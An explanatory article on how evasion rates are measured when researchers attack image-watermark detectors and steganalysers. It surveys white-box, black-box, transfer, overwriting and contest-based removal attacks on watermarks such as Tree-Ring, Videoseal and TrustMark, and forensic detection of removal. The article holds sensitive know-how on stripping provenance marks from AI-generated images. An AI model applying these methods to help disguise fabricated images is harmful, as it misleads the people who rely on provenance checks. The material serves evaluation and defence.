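# Designed and realised evasion rates in adversarial evaluations

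## What is an evasion rate, and when is it designed or realised?

An adversarial evaluation is a test in which researchers attack a detector and count how often the attack gets past it. Some detectors look for a watermark, a faint signal that an AI company places in its generated images so that it can recognise them later. Others look for a message hidden in an ordinary photograph. The main result is the evasion rate, the percentage of attacks that get past the detector, which many papers call the attack success rate (ASR). The researchers choose the detector, how strict it is and what the attacker knows. Attackers and defenders elsewhere make different choices, and the evasion rate can then be much lower or higher than the published one.

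### A score and a threshold

Almost any detector of this sort computes a score for each item and flags the item if the score is above a threshold. Some unmarked items score high by chance, so a lower threshold catches more marked items but also raises more false alarms. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of marked items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked items that it flags. Designers usually choose an acceptable FPR and set the threshold to match. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe doing this in *SynthID-Image* for the watermark that Google puts on its AI-generated images. They train the detector first, then calibrate the threshold to a target FPR.

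The evasion rate applies the same arithmetic to items that somebody has attacked:

evasion rate = attacked items the detector fails to flag ÷ all attacked items = 1 − TPR on attacked items

If researchers run a removal attack on 1,000 watermarked images and the detector still flags 150, the true positive rate (TPR) on attacked images is 15% and the evasion rate is 85%. Some studies add a quality condition, so that an image the attack has badly degraded doesn't count as a success.

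An evasion rate depends heavily on the detector's threshold. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, convert each score into a p-value, which is the chance that an unmarked image would look at least as marked as this one. Their detector flags an image when the p-value is below one in a million, and an attack succeeds when it raises the p-value above that threshold. An attacked image with a p-value of one in 100,000 would therefore count as a successful evasion, even though that p-value is still strong evidence of a watermark by ordinary standards. If the threshold were one in 10,000, the same image would count as a failed evasion.

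A deployed detector also applies one threshold to every input. Gowal and colleagues criticise earlier work for neglecting this. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of edit, such as cropping or compression, makes a watermark look more robust than it will be in use.

### Who attacks and who defends

Google's system is a representative example of image watermarking. One neural network, the encoder, makes changes to a finished image that are too small for people to notice, and a second network, the decoder, looks for those changes later. Gowal and colleagues report that the system has marked over ten billion images and video frames. The defender is whoever runs the decoder. The usual attacker is a remover, who knows or strongly suspects that an image is marked and wants to remove the mark while keeping the image usable. Companies have announced that they watermark, so the mark's existence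 is not secret. Other attackers are forgers, who want the mark to appear on an image that never had it. A successful forgery is a false positive, so an evasion rate does not measure it.

Steganography is hiding a message so that nobody notices there is one, and steganalysis is trying to detect it. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (Chaumont, 2019) describes this in the field's long-standing way, as a game with three players. Alice wants to send Bob a message without arousing suspicion, so she takes a picture, the cover image, and alters it slightly to carry the message. The result is called a stego image. Eve watches the channel and must decide whether each picture is a cover or a stego image. In evasion terms, Alice is the attacker and Eve the defender, although much of the field's literature calls Eve's work the attack. Unlike someone removing a watermark,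 Alice can choose the picture, and she can send a shorter message if she is worried about detection. Eve doesn't know whether there is a message to find.

### Designed and realised

The designed rate is the evasion rate under the conditions that an evaluation fixes in advance. The realised rate is the evasion rate under the conditions that an actual attacker and defender face. These two names are used here for convenience; the literature uses the terms threat models, adaptive attacks and mismatch. Researchers have long complained that the two sets of conditions differ. *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*, a position paper, acknowledges that most published results in its field, including its authors' own, apply "in laboratory conditions".

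Evaluations describe the attacker's access more carefully than any other condition. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about how the detector works and can compute which tiny change to an image would lower the detector's score fastest. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and see the detector's output. With no-box access, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the detector. Gesny and Giboulot divide no-box attackers into "oracle" attackers, who guide their edits with a stand-in for the detector, such as a model trained to judge which images look better, and "blind" attackers, who edit without any such guide. With beige-box access, the attacker knows which watermarking method made the mark but has neither the key nor the detector.

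Seven more conditions can separate the two rates:

- The detector's version. A watermark already in circulation cannot change, but Gowal and colleagues point out that its owner can update the decoder at any time, so an attack tuned to an old decoder may meet a new one. In live steganalysis Chaumont gives the last move to the other side, because Alice can change her method while Eve's detector stays as it is.
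- The threshold, which a defender may set far more strictly than the evaluators did, or may misjudge.
- Where the content comes from: which cameras, which editing software, which image generator.
- The number of tries. Many evaluations run an attack once per image, while a real attacker can keep going until something works.
- The quality budget, meaning the largest change to the content that still counts as success. Gowal and colleagues note that attackers may put up with visible damage, which makes their job easier.
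- Cost. Gesny and Giboulot allow their black-box attacker 2,000 queries per image. A service that limits queries might never let anybody get that far, and Google's stated goal is to make black-box attacks too expensive to run at scale, which is a different thing from making them impossible.
- The attacker's aim. A score below the threshold is what evaluators can count. A remover may really want the picture to pass for a genuine photograph, and Alice needs Bob to be able to read the message.

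Access and the quality budget together can make the realised rate much lower than the designed one. Gesny and Giboulot attacked 200 photographs marked with two recent neural-network watermarks, Videoseal and TrustMark, and measured the damage as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a decibel scale on which higher means closer to the original. White-box attacks removed the marks at around 60 dB, which for an image with 255 brightness levels is a typical change of about a quarter of one level, too small to see. Blind attacks needed 30 dB or lower, a change of roughly eight levels or more. If an attacker won't go below 40 dB, for example, the evasion rate is close to 100% with white-box access and close to zero with no access. A white-box figure would therefore badly overstate how often somebody with a phone and a photo editor would succeed. The size of the overstatement is less certain, because the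 study left out crops, rotations and other geometric edits, for which it said watermark designers have general remedies. A blind attacker might do better against a system without those remedies.

The source of the content can instead raise the evasion rate. *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)*, by Levecque, Klein and colleagues, describes earlier experiments on detectors trained with photographs that one piece of software had developed from raw camera data. Such a detector works well on other photographs from the same software, but can become completely ineffective on photographs from different software, even when the pictures show nearly the same things. This is called cover-source mismatch. Suppose a detector catches 90% of stego images in the laboratory at an FPR of 1%, so that 10% evade it. If its scores on the new photographs no longer separate cover from stego at all, it flags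 the same share of both. With the FPR still at 1%, it catches 1% of the stego images and 99% evade it. This can happen even if Alice uses no special technique and doesn't know which software developed Eve's training photographs.

### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

Evaluators who grant the attacker white-box access usually know that most real attackers won't have it. They do it because of a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant the code books, tables and devices that many people in an army would have to carry, not the key, which correspondents can change. Any engagement involving one of those people could expose the whole system. Claude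 Shannon later put the rule as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and everything else, including the algorithm, counts as public knowledge.

Gesny and Giboulot observe that modern neural-network watermark detectors have no real equivalent of a key, so nothing protects the mark once the detector is public. Google keeps its decoder private but tests it against attacks stronger than those it expects, reasoning that a detector that withstands a white-box attacker should also withstand a black-box one. This is sound engineering, but the resulting rate is deliberately pessimistic only about the attacker's knowledge, and readers can easily mistake it for a worst case overall. An attacker with full access who tries once, on the evaluators' own images and at their threshold, may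 still be less likely to evade detection than one who knows nothing about the detector but tries fifty times on images it handles badly.

The standard laboratory test in steganalysis favours the detector, Eve. It assumes what Chaumont calls a "clairvoyant" Eve, who already has the sort of knowledge about the sender Alice's methods that a real Eve would have to guess. Chaumont considers this unrealistic and much more effective than real-world steganalysis. The assumption is suitably cautious for Alice, since a method that hides messages from a clairvoyant Eve should also hide them from an ordinary one. But it makes the designed evasion rate lower than the share of messages a real Eve would miss, which is the opposite error from that of a white-box watermark test.

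### When hidden messages are rare

Even a detector that performs exactly as published can produce mostly false alarms when hidden messages are rare. Suppose that 1,000,000 images pass through a channel and 100 of them hide a message, and that Eve's detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It finds 90 of the 100 messages, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 images without a message, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,089 flagged images, only about one in 112 hides a message.

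If π is the share of images that hide a message, the share of alarms that are correct is

π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

When π is 0.0001, only one image in 10,000 is not innocent. For even half of her alarms to be correct, Eve needs an FPR of about 0.009%, which is less than a hundredth of her current rate.

Real channels are larger than this. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* puts Instagram's uploads at 95 million photographs on an average day, so an FPR of 1% would produce about 950,000 false alarms daily. False alarms are also a problem outside mass surveillance. *Cover-aware Steganalysis* describes an investigator who searches a suspect's computer with a detector that has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. On a drive with 10,000 pictures, that detector would flag about 500 even if the suspect had never hidden anything.

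So Eve has to raise the threshold. Levecque and colleagues aim for an FPR of one in a million, which in the channel above would mean about one false alarm. Checking an FPR of one in a billion by experiment would require more than ten billion innocent images, so they derive the threshold from statistical theory. Their first version met the chosen FPR on artificial images made of independent random pixels, but not on real photographs, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other. They fixed this by discarding the smooth parts of each picture and comparing the rest with a sample of real covers. The revised detector meets the chosen FPR, but at low FPRs it catches far fewer stego images than an older method that doesn't guarantee an FPR.

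A stricter threshold always reduces detection, by an amount that depends on the detector. In the limit, a detector that labels every image innocent raises no false alarms and finds no messages. Suppose, for illustration, that Eve moves to an FPR of one in 100,000 and her TPR drops from 90% to 40%. She now gets about ten false alarms and 40 real messages, few enough to work through. But 60 of Alice's 100 messages get past her, whereas the published rates implied that ten would.

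## How much does the rate depend on what the attacker knows?

Image watermarks allow the cleanest test of how an attacker's knowledge affects the evasion rate, because researchers can vary the attacker's access while keeping the marked images, detector and threshold the same. Gesny and Giboulot ran such a test with three watermarks and four kinds of attacker. More access made the watermarks easier to remove. It also changed which watermark performed best, so a ranking under one kind of access can be wrong under another.

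### Four attackers, three watermarks

Two of the watermarks were the neural-network schemes Videoseal and TrustMark. The third, Broken-Arrows, is a hand-designed scheme from 2008. It breaks a picture into wavelet coefficients, which are numbers describing detail at different scales, and shifts them towards a secret direction known to anyone who holds the key. Its detector flags a picture when the angle between the picture's coefficients and that direction is small enough.

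Videoseal and TrustMark normally carry messages of 256 and 100 bits, respectively. Gesny and Giboulot ignored the messages and put the decoders' raw outputs through the same angle test, so that each scheme was tested only for the presence of a mark. This allowed all three schemes to use the same one-in-a-million FPR. The 200 test photographs were 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

The three marks also had the same strength, a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 42 dB between the original and the watermarked image. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula is

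PSNR = −10 × log₁₀(mean squared difference between the two images)

At 42 dB the mean squared difference is about 0.000063. Its square root, 0.0079, is the typical change to a pixel, or about two levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Lowering the PSNR by 20 dB makes the typical change ten times as large. A separate PSNR measures the damage done by an attack, comparing the attacked image with the watermarked one.

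| Attacker | What the attacker has | Videoseal and TrustMark | Broken-Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The whole detector, and for Broken-Arrows the key as well | Removal at around 60 dB | Complete removal only at around 40 dB |
| Black-box | 2,000 yes-or-no answers per image | Complete removal with much less damage | Complete removal costs up to 15 dB more |
| Oracle | A stand-in that guides the edits | Videoseal is safest below 35 dB; TrustMark is weakest over most of the range | Safest at 35 dB and above |
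| Blind | Nothing | Removal at 30 dB or lower; Videoseal slightly ahead, TrustMark last | Removal at 30 dB or lower |

The white-box attacker beat Videoseal and TrustMark with a change of a quarter of a level, an eighth of the change the watermark itself had made. Their detectors are neural networks, which learn from a limited number of examples and so have blind spots where a tiny change of the right kind pushes the score below the threshold. Anyone who can run calculations through the network finds these spots quickly. Broken-Arrows has none, because its detector follows a simple geometric rule. Removing its mark took a typical change of about two and a half levels, slightly more than the mark itself. The attacker on Broken-Arrows also had the key, which should stay secret under Kerckhoffs's rule. Gesny and Giboulot acknowledge that sharing the key is unfair to Broken-Arrows, but they did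 it because a formula then gives the smallest change that works.

The black-box gap of nearly 15 dB means a typical change five to six times as large. This surprised Gesny and Giboulot, since the Broken-Arrows detector has the simple shape that their black-box attack was designed for. The attack starts with a badly damaged picture that evades the detector, then works back towards the watermarked one while still evading. Against Broken-Arrows the starting pictures were worse, and 2,000 queries weren't enough to make up the difference. An attacker with more queries ought to get closer to the 40 dB that the formula allows, so the black-box rate depends on the query limit as well as the type of access.

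The order changes when the attacker can't consult the detector. Blind spots then matter much less, because the attacker can't aim at them, and it matters more whether a general-purpose edit happens to destroy the part of the image that holds the mark. One of the oracle attacks passes the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from the code. This discards medium-scale detail, where Broken-Arrows hides part of its signal. The other oracle attack follows a model that judges which images look better. It worked well on TrustMark, less well on Videoseal, and had no effect on Broken-Arrows.

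Broken-Arrows was the hardest mark to remove for an attacker who insists on 35 dB or better, a typical pixel change of at most four and a half levels, but Videoseal was harder for an attacker who accepts more damage. Of the ordinary edits that Gesny and Giboulot tried as blind attacks, only extreme JPEG compression had any effect.

They conclude that the older scheme is more secure and about as robust. This holds when attackers can query or obtain the detector. An operator who keeps the detector private and expects attackers who don't mind visible damage would have a slight reason to prefer Videoseal. The evidence for the general claim about old and new methods is also thin, because it covers one old scheme and two new ones, and the new ones were built to carry long messages, an ability this test didn't measure.

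### Training a substitute for the detector

An attacker who can't reach the detector can train a substitute, called a surrogate, and look for a change to the picture that defeats the surrogate. If the surrogate and the real detector have similar weaknesses, the same change may defeat both. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks*, used up to 100 surrogates, each a watermarking system with its own encoder and decoder. For each image, they searched for a single change that would make every surrogate misread the watermark. They trained the surrogates on images from one generator, DALL-E 2, and the targets on images from two others, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Some targets also differed from the surrogates in network design or message length. The detectors had an FPR of at most one in 10,000, and each test used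 1,000 images.

With 100 surrogates, Hu and colleagues' attack had an evasion rate above 85% for every target design and message length in the main experiment. Earlier transfer attacks used a single surrogate or treated the detector as an ordinary image classifier. Most scored 0% on the same targets, and the best reached 10%, even though it used the target's own encoder, which Hu and colleagues' attack does not need. A low no-box rate may therefore mean only that nobody has yet tried a good no-box attack.

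Wu and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *The Efficacy of Transfer-based No-box Attacks on Image Watermarking*, examined an earlier draft of the same work and argued that its attacker knew more than the no-box label implies. In the main experiment, the surrogates and the targets all used one watermarking method, HiDDeN. Wu and Chandrasekaran used up to 50 of the original HiDDeN surrogates to attack three other methods, StegaStamp, RivaGAN and MBRS. The evasion rate never exceeded 21.1%, compared with 99.8% for the same attack on a HiDDeN target. They also retrained MBRS to resemble the surrogates more closely, with the same training images, image size and simulated noise, but the attack still failed.

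The original work includes a test across methods, in which Hu and colleagues report more than 77% evasion against five targets. But every target was closely related to the surrogates, half of which were HiDDeN and half StegaStamp. Four of the targets were those two methods and hardened versions of them. The fifth, Stable Signature, learns its mark from HiDDeN, as Wu and Chandrasekaran point out. Hu and colleagues also report high evasion against an unrelated hand-designed watermark, but this is weaker evidence because ordinary noise can remove watermarks of that type anyway. They say they don't know how well the attack would work against an entirely new method.

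An attacker who knows the target's method doesn't need many surrogates or a large computing budget. The original attack's evasion rate was close to zero with fewer than five surrogates, but Wu and Chandrasekaran built a much simpler attack that uses one surrogate and no search. When surrogate and target used the same method, the simpler attack matched or beat the 50-surrogate attack in 11 of 12 configurations. It processed 1,000 images in under half a second, compared with about 40 minutes for the original, though it left more visible damage. Both attacks depend on the surrogate and target sharing a method, and both failed against the other methods.

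The comparison is complicated because the two papers measure pixel changes on different scales. Both cap the change to any pixel at 0.25, but Hu and colleagues express it as a fraction of the full brightness range, whereas Wu and Chandrasekaran use pixel values from −1 to 1, where 0.25 is an eighth of the range. Wu and Chandrasekaran therefore seem to have allowed their attackers half as large a change. This tighter limit might explain some of the failures, but it can't explain all of the contrast, because it was enough for 99.8% evasion on HiDDeN.

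The higher figure is more realistic if a company uses a published watermarking method, because an attacker can train surrogates of that method, and of every other popular one to be safe. If the company uses a private design, the 21.1% ceiling is the better guide, although neither paper tests a large mixture of methods against a target unrelated to all of them. Wu and Chandrasekaran think the average attacker would do worse still, because companies rarely say which watermark they use and attackers tend to prefer methods that take fewer resources.

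### One public part of a private generator

Tree-Ring is a watermark for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. It places a pattern of rings in the starting noise. To check an image, the detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. The mark affects the layout of the whole picture and survives ordinary edits well. Running the process backwards seems to require the generator, which its owner keeps private.

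In *A Crack in the Bark*, Lin and Juarez (2025) found that an attacker needs only a small part of the generator. Most diffusion models work on a compressed form of the image and use an autoencoder to convert between that form and pixels. Training an autoencoder is expensive, so developers reuse public ones, and several companies with commercial generators have published theirs. Traces of the rings remain in the compressed form. Lin and Juarez used the public autoencoder to train a classifier to distinguish Tree-Ring images from others, then altered marked images until the classifier no longer recognised them.

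Without an attack, the Tree-Ring detector had a TPR of 96.8% at an FPR of 1%. The attack cut the TPR to 3.9%, so the evasion rate rose from 3.2% to 96.1%, with little loss of image quality. The attacker never used the detector and had no unmarked output from the generator, only public photographs for comparison.

The evasion rate depends heavily on whether the attacker has the right autoencoder. When Lin and Juarez used a version of the generator's autoencoder that other developers had trained further, the rate was 87.5%. With an autoencoder of a different design, it was 51.4%, about the same as for a classifier trained directly on pixels. Against a generator that has no autoencoder, it was 52%. An operator who trains a private autoencoder could therefore expect to catch about half the attacked images instead of one in 25, but this requires extra training that most developers have chosen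 to avoid.

Access to the generator also matters. Lin and Juarez trained the classifier on 7,000 watermarked images, which an attacker could collect by sending prompts to the service. They suggest that an operator could limit how many images anyone receives under one key, or change keys regularly. An attacker with a few dozen images might do much worse, but they did not measure how the evasion rate falls with fewer images. The usual labels don't make this kind of access clear. Under the definitions used for detectors, this is a no-box attacker, but Lin and Juarez call the access black-box because the attacker can query the generator.

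### Covering one watermark with another

Training classifiers and surrogates takes some skill. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) considered a casual user who only runs a free watermarking tool on a picture that already has a watermark. A watermark encoder, like a removal attack, makes a small change that moves a detector's score. The second mark can disturb the first enough that the detector misses it.

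The first test assumed a beige-box user, who knows which method made the original mark. It compared six watermarking tools against eight schemes. For schemes that add the mark to a finished picture, the most damaging choice was usually to apply the same method again with a new message. Two schemes, Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, mark the image during generation, so nobody can reapply them to an existing picture. A tool called ZoDiac removed both marks almost completely.

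Bulychev and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the user knows the method. They trained a classifier to recognise the eight schemes, plus unmarked images, from 500 examples of each. It was correct on 95.3% of images like its training images and 87.8% of images from a different collection. The table shows results for the full attack on the second collection, at an FPR of 1%, with the classifier choosing which tool to apply. For comparison, it also shows results for the best of three general-purpose attacks that rebuild the image with a generative model and do no more visible damage.

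| Original watermark | Evasion rate, second watermark | Evasion rate, best general-purpose attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 97.1% | 92.0% |
| Stable Signature | 96.1% | 98.6% |
| Video Seal | 95.4% | 74.0% |
| StegaStamp | 77.8% | 1.6% |
| Tree-Ring | 72.0% | 4.0% |
| ZoDiac | 53.6% | 2.2% |
| WAM | 13.8% | 98.6% |
| RoSteALS | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Knowing the watermarking method made a very large difference against StegaStamp, Tree-Ring and ZoDiac, on which general-purpose attacks had little effect, but almost no difference against Pixel Seal and Stable Signature. Against WAM, the recommended attack of adding a second watermark did far worse than passing the image through an autoencoder, so choosing an attack by method can make it less effective when the rule for choosing is poor.

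The table also gives some idea of how much less effective the attack is when the user has to guess the watermarking method. For Tree-Ring, a user who knew the method pushed detection almost to zero. When the user relied on the classifier instead, detection stayed at 28%, mainly because the classifier mistook 62 marked images for unmarked ones and the attack skipped them. The classifier's other mistakes did not weaken the attack. It often confused Tree-Ring with ZoDiac, but the recommended tool is the same for both.

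Some of these figures depend on how success is defined. Attacked RoSteALS images evaded the detector less than 1% of the time, but the share of message bits that the decoder read correctly fell from 99.4% to 74.9%, too low for error correction to recover the message. An operator who needs the message to trace who made the image would have lost it, even though the attack counts as a failure if the operator only checks whether a watermark is present. The attacked image does still contain a watermark, but it is the new one.

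Bulychev and colleagues seem to overstate how little their attacker needs when they say that it is difficult to imagine one with less capability. The casual user needs a working encoder for the original method, or for another that happens to disrupt it, and a company can keep its encoder private. The classifier can also identify only eight schemes. It would have to label a picture marked with a ninth as one of the eight or as unmarked, and Bulychev and colleagues did not test how well the attack would then work. Still, the attack is a real threat to published schemes with public tools, and it takes few resources to carry out.

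### A contest with a scoreboard

A contest brings in many more attacks than an individual study, which tests those its authors thought of. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted *Erasing the Invisible* from 18 July to 31 October 2024, a contest that invited teams to remove invisible watermarks from images while keeping the images looking good. It had two tracks. According to the contest's *Competition 101*, entrants in the black-box track received only a folder of watermarked images, while those in the beige-box track also received details of the watermarking techniques. Neither group received the detector. "Black-box" here means that entrants didn't know the watermarking method, not that they could query a detector on any image they liked.

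*A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, by the organisers Ding, An and colleagues, reports 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images while preserving high visual quality. The same team won both tracks, and Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) describe its methods in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*. The team's removal rate was 95.7% in the black-box track and 96.3% in the beige-box track, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

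Each track had 300 images, so the detector still flagged about 13 of the winners' black-box images and about 11 of their beige-box images, a difference well within chance. The results for StegaStamp and Tree-Ring above suggest that knowing the watermarking method does help, so the rates were probably similar because the black-box entrants worked the methods out. Shamshad and colleagues examined all 300 images by eye, along with their frequency patterns, and sorted them into four groups by the traces they found. For three of the groups, they reused techniques from the beige-box track, where they had been told that the marks were variants of StegaStamp and Tree-Ring. They used a fully general attack only on the fourth group, which had no visible traces, and those images lost the most quality. The two tracks also used different images, so the contest was not a controlled comparison of the two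 kinds of knowledge.

The scoring rule also affected the rates. Teams competed on a single score that combined detection and image quality. In the beige-box track, an early version of the winners' method left only 2.3% of images detectable but did more visible damage. They improved the quality, accepted 3.7% detection, and got a better combined score. An attacker who cared less about appearance could have kept the more effective version. On the other hand, the quality score included PSNR, which penalises some changes that people hardly notice. Shifting a picture slightly to one side, for example, changes nearly every pixel value and lowers the PSNR, though the picture looks the same. Some of the winners' images lost points in this way.

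Most of the other differences between a contestant and an outsider also favour the contestant, and the biggest is feedback. Teams could submit to the leaderboard up to five times a day in each track, and each time they learned how many watermarks the real detector still found. Over a month, that allowed up to 150 scored attempts per track on the same 300 images. Shamshad and colleagues tuned the strength of their attack separately for each group of images and used leaderboard results to decide which generative model removed watermarks best. The final score came from those same images. Settings chosen this way would probably do somewhat worse on new images with the same watermarks, but the published results include no such images to show by how much.

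Suppose an attack works on 90% of images. A contestant can see from the score that 30 of 300 marks remain, change the settings and try again. An outsider with one picture and no detector has a one-in-ten chance of failure and can't tell whether the attack worked. A classifier like the one Bulychev and colleagues trained could serve as a rough check, but only for schemes it has learned to recognise.

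The contestants also knew a lot about the watermarks, even in the black-box track. Every image had one, so nobody wasted effort on unwatermarked images or degraded them needlessly. Each scheme had dozens of images, which made shared traces much easier to spot than in a single image. The winners could match most of those traces to published methods that researchers had already attacked. An attacker outside the contest may have only one image, from a company whose scheme no outside researcher has studied.

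The 95.7% is the best result out of 298 teams, and the 89% is an average over the five best. Both are good estimates of what skilled and persistent attackers can do to known schemes when they can check their progress on a scoreboard. The typical entrant presumably did worse, and an outsider who copies the winning method without the scoreboard would have to guess which settings suit the picture. But an outsider who needs only one usable picture has an advantage over the contestants, who had to submit all 300 images, including the difficult ones. The outsider can generate several pictures and choose the one that looks easiest, or publish them all and hope that one evades detection.

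## Does fooling the watermark detector achieve the attacker's aim?

Like most studies of watermark removal, the NeurIPS contest scored only watermark detection and image quality. But somebody who strips the watermark from a fabricated news photograph usually wants people to take it for an ordinary picture. Removal can leave traces in the pixels, and if someone runs a second detector that recognises them, the picture attracts suspicion even though the watermark is gone. The usual evasion rate then overstates how often attackers get what they want.

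### Three conditions on the same image

Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, call the missing requirement forensic stealth. They define it through a game in which a defender studies many labelled examples of clean images and of one remover's outputs, then guesses which kind a new image is. The remover has forensic stealth if no efficient method of guessing does noticeably better than chance. Evading one detector doesn't establish forensic stealth, because a different detector might still succeed, and one good detector is enough to rule it out.

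For experiments, they use a narrower test with one fixed forensic detector. Each attacked image gets a joint success indicator, J:

J = 1 if V = 0 and d ≤ τ and F = 0; otherwise J = 0

V is 1 if the watermark detector finds the mark, and F is 1 if the forensic detector flags the image as the product of watermark removal. d is the visible change from the watermarked image, and τ is the quality budget. The joint success rate is the average of J over all attacked images.

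Multiplying the three success rates gives the joint rate only if the conditions are statistically independent, and they often aren't. Goonatilake and Ateniese found a clear example when they tried to build a stealthier remover. It produced many slightly different versions of each image and used two forensic classifiers to help choose among them. They tested it on 30 images and checked the results with the watermark detector and a separate forensic detector that the remover had not used.

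| Images | Watermark removed | Image intact | Forensic detector evaded | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rate over all 30 | 86.7% | 100% | 13.3% | 0% |

Multiplying the three rates (0.867 × 1 × 0.133) gives 11.6%, which would be three or four images. The actual number was zero, because the four images that evaded the forensic detector were the four that still had their watermark. A likely reason is that a gentler change leaves less trace but also removes less of the watermark.

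Separate rates do set limits on the joint rate. If the three rates are a, b and c, then

max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ joint success rate ≤ min(a, b, c)

In the example, the joint rate had to lie between 0% and 13.3%. Only checking all three conditions on each image could say where.

### Six removers and 750 images

The main experiment used the pseudorandom-code (PRC) watermark from *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024), by Gunn, Zhao and Song. Like Tree-Ring, it places a signal in the starting noise of a diffusion model, but the signal should look random to anybody without the secret key. If nobody without the key can tell marked images from unmarked ones, any difference a forensic detector finds after removal must come from the removal, so Goonatilake and Ateniese could train their forensic detectors partly on images that had never had a watermark. They acknowledge that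 the guarantee of undetectability doesn't cover the photographs and artworks they mixed in with generated images, and that other researchers have since shown that about four million operations are enough to distinguish the practical version of the code from random noise.

They tested six removers, which work in four different ways:

- UnMarker adjusts the pixels directly to disrupt whatever features might carry a watermark.
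- WatermarkAttacker and CtrlRegen+ partly destroy the image and have a diffusion model reconstruct it. CtrlRegen+ has extra guidance to preserve layout and colour.
- The Next Frame Prediction Attack (NFPA) and Boundary Leakage estimate how a diffusion model would represent the image, disturb that representation and rebuild the picture from it.
- *Watermarks in the Sand* repaints small patches again and again, keeping a change only if a quality score doesn't fall. Its inventors devised it to prove that no strong watermark can survive an attacker with certain powers.

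Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a separate forensic detector for each remover, using a standard image classifier to tell that remover's outputs from clean images. The image pool for three of the removers held 157,984 images, half clean and half processed, and the others had smaller pools. The researchers also applied ordinary edits, such as cropping, blurring and JPEG compression, to a sample of both halves, so that the edits wouldn't reveal which half an image came from. They used separate images to set each detector's threshold for a target FPR of 1%, then kept it fixed. On the test images, the FPR was between 0.77% and 1.12%, and every detector caught at least 99% of its remover's outputs.

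The joint test covered five of the removers, each run on 150 watermarked images. Boundary Leakage was left out because its code wasn't public and only images released by its inventors were available. An image counted as intact if its LPIPS score was 0.35 or lower. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing the features a neural network extracts from them, which matches human judgement better than comparing pixels.

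| Remover | TPR of its forensic detector | Watermark removed | Image intact | Forensic detector evaded | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 99.92% | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 99.95% | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| WatermarkAttacker | 99.82% | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA | 99.59% | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| *Watermarks in the Sand* | 99.09% | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Boundary Leakage | 99.53% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

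Under the usual two conditions, 317 of the 750 images (42%) count as successes. (In every row, all 150 images met one of the conditions, so the count for the other is the number that met both.) Adding the third condition leaves only one success, and UnMarker's success rate falls from 100% to 0%.

A remover with no successes in 150 tries, such as UnMarker, could still have a true joint rate as high as about 2% under these conditions. If the true rate were r, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − r)¹⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when r is 1.98%. The single success for *Watermarks in the Sand* is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.02% to 3.66%. It is also unsurprising, since a detector with a TPR of 99.09% should miss one or two images in 150. The total of one success in 750 tries combines five very different removers, so it isn't an estimate of how well removal works in general.

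Goonatilake and Ateniese chose the quality limit of 0.35 for this evaluation, and a looser one would turn many of the NFPA failures into successes under the usual two conditions. The joint count would still be one, however loose the limit, because only one image in 750 evaded its forensic detector.

WatermarkAttacker removed the watermark from one of 150 images, but the forensic detector for that attack flagged all 150. The forensic detectors identify images that have been through a particular process, whether or not the process removed the watermark.

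### What the forensic detectors might have learned instead

A detector can reach 99% by learning something unrelated to removal, such as file size. In the UnMarker data, clean files averaged 366 KB and processed ones 485 KB. Size alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.765. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen processed image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. Goonatilake and Ateniese re-saved every image as an uncompressed bitmap, which strips the metadata and makes all the files the same size. File size then did no better than chance, while the UnMarker detector's AUROC stayed at 0.9998. The other five detectors' results didn't change either.

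Generative processing is harder to rule out as the thing the detectors recognise. Five of the six removers pass the image through a generative model, and most of the clean images had not been through that step. A detector that recognised only the generative model would also flag images that people had edited with an AI tool for innocent reasons. To check for this, Goonatilake and Ateniese made harmless, lighter versions of each process, such as repainting about 2% of the pixels or regenerating the image with very little added noise. At a score threshold of 0.5, the detectors flagged between 0.4% and 4% of these images, with the highest rate for NFPA (49 of 1,231).

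Light generative processing doesn't usually trigger the detectors. But the controls were processed more lightly than the attacked images, so a detector might still flag an innocent image after heavy AI editing. This matters a lot to a platform deciding whether it can trust the flag, but little to an attacker, who gets caught either way.

### Tuning images to evade the forensic detector

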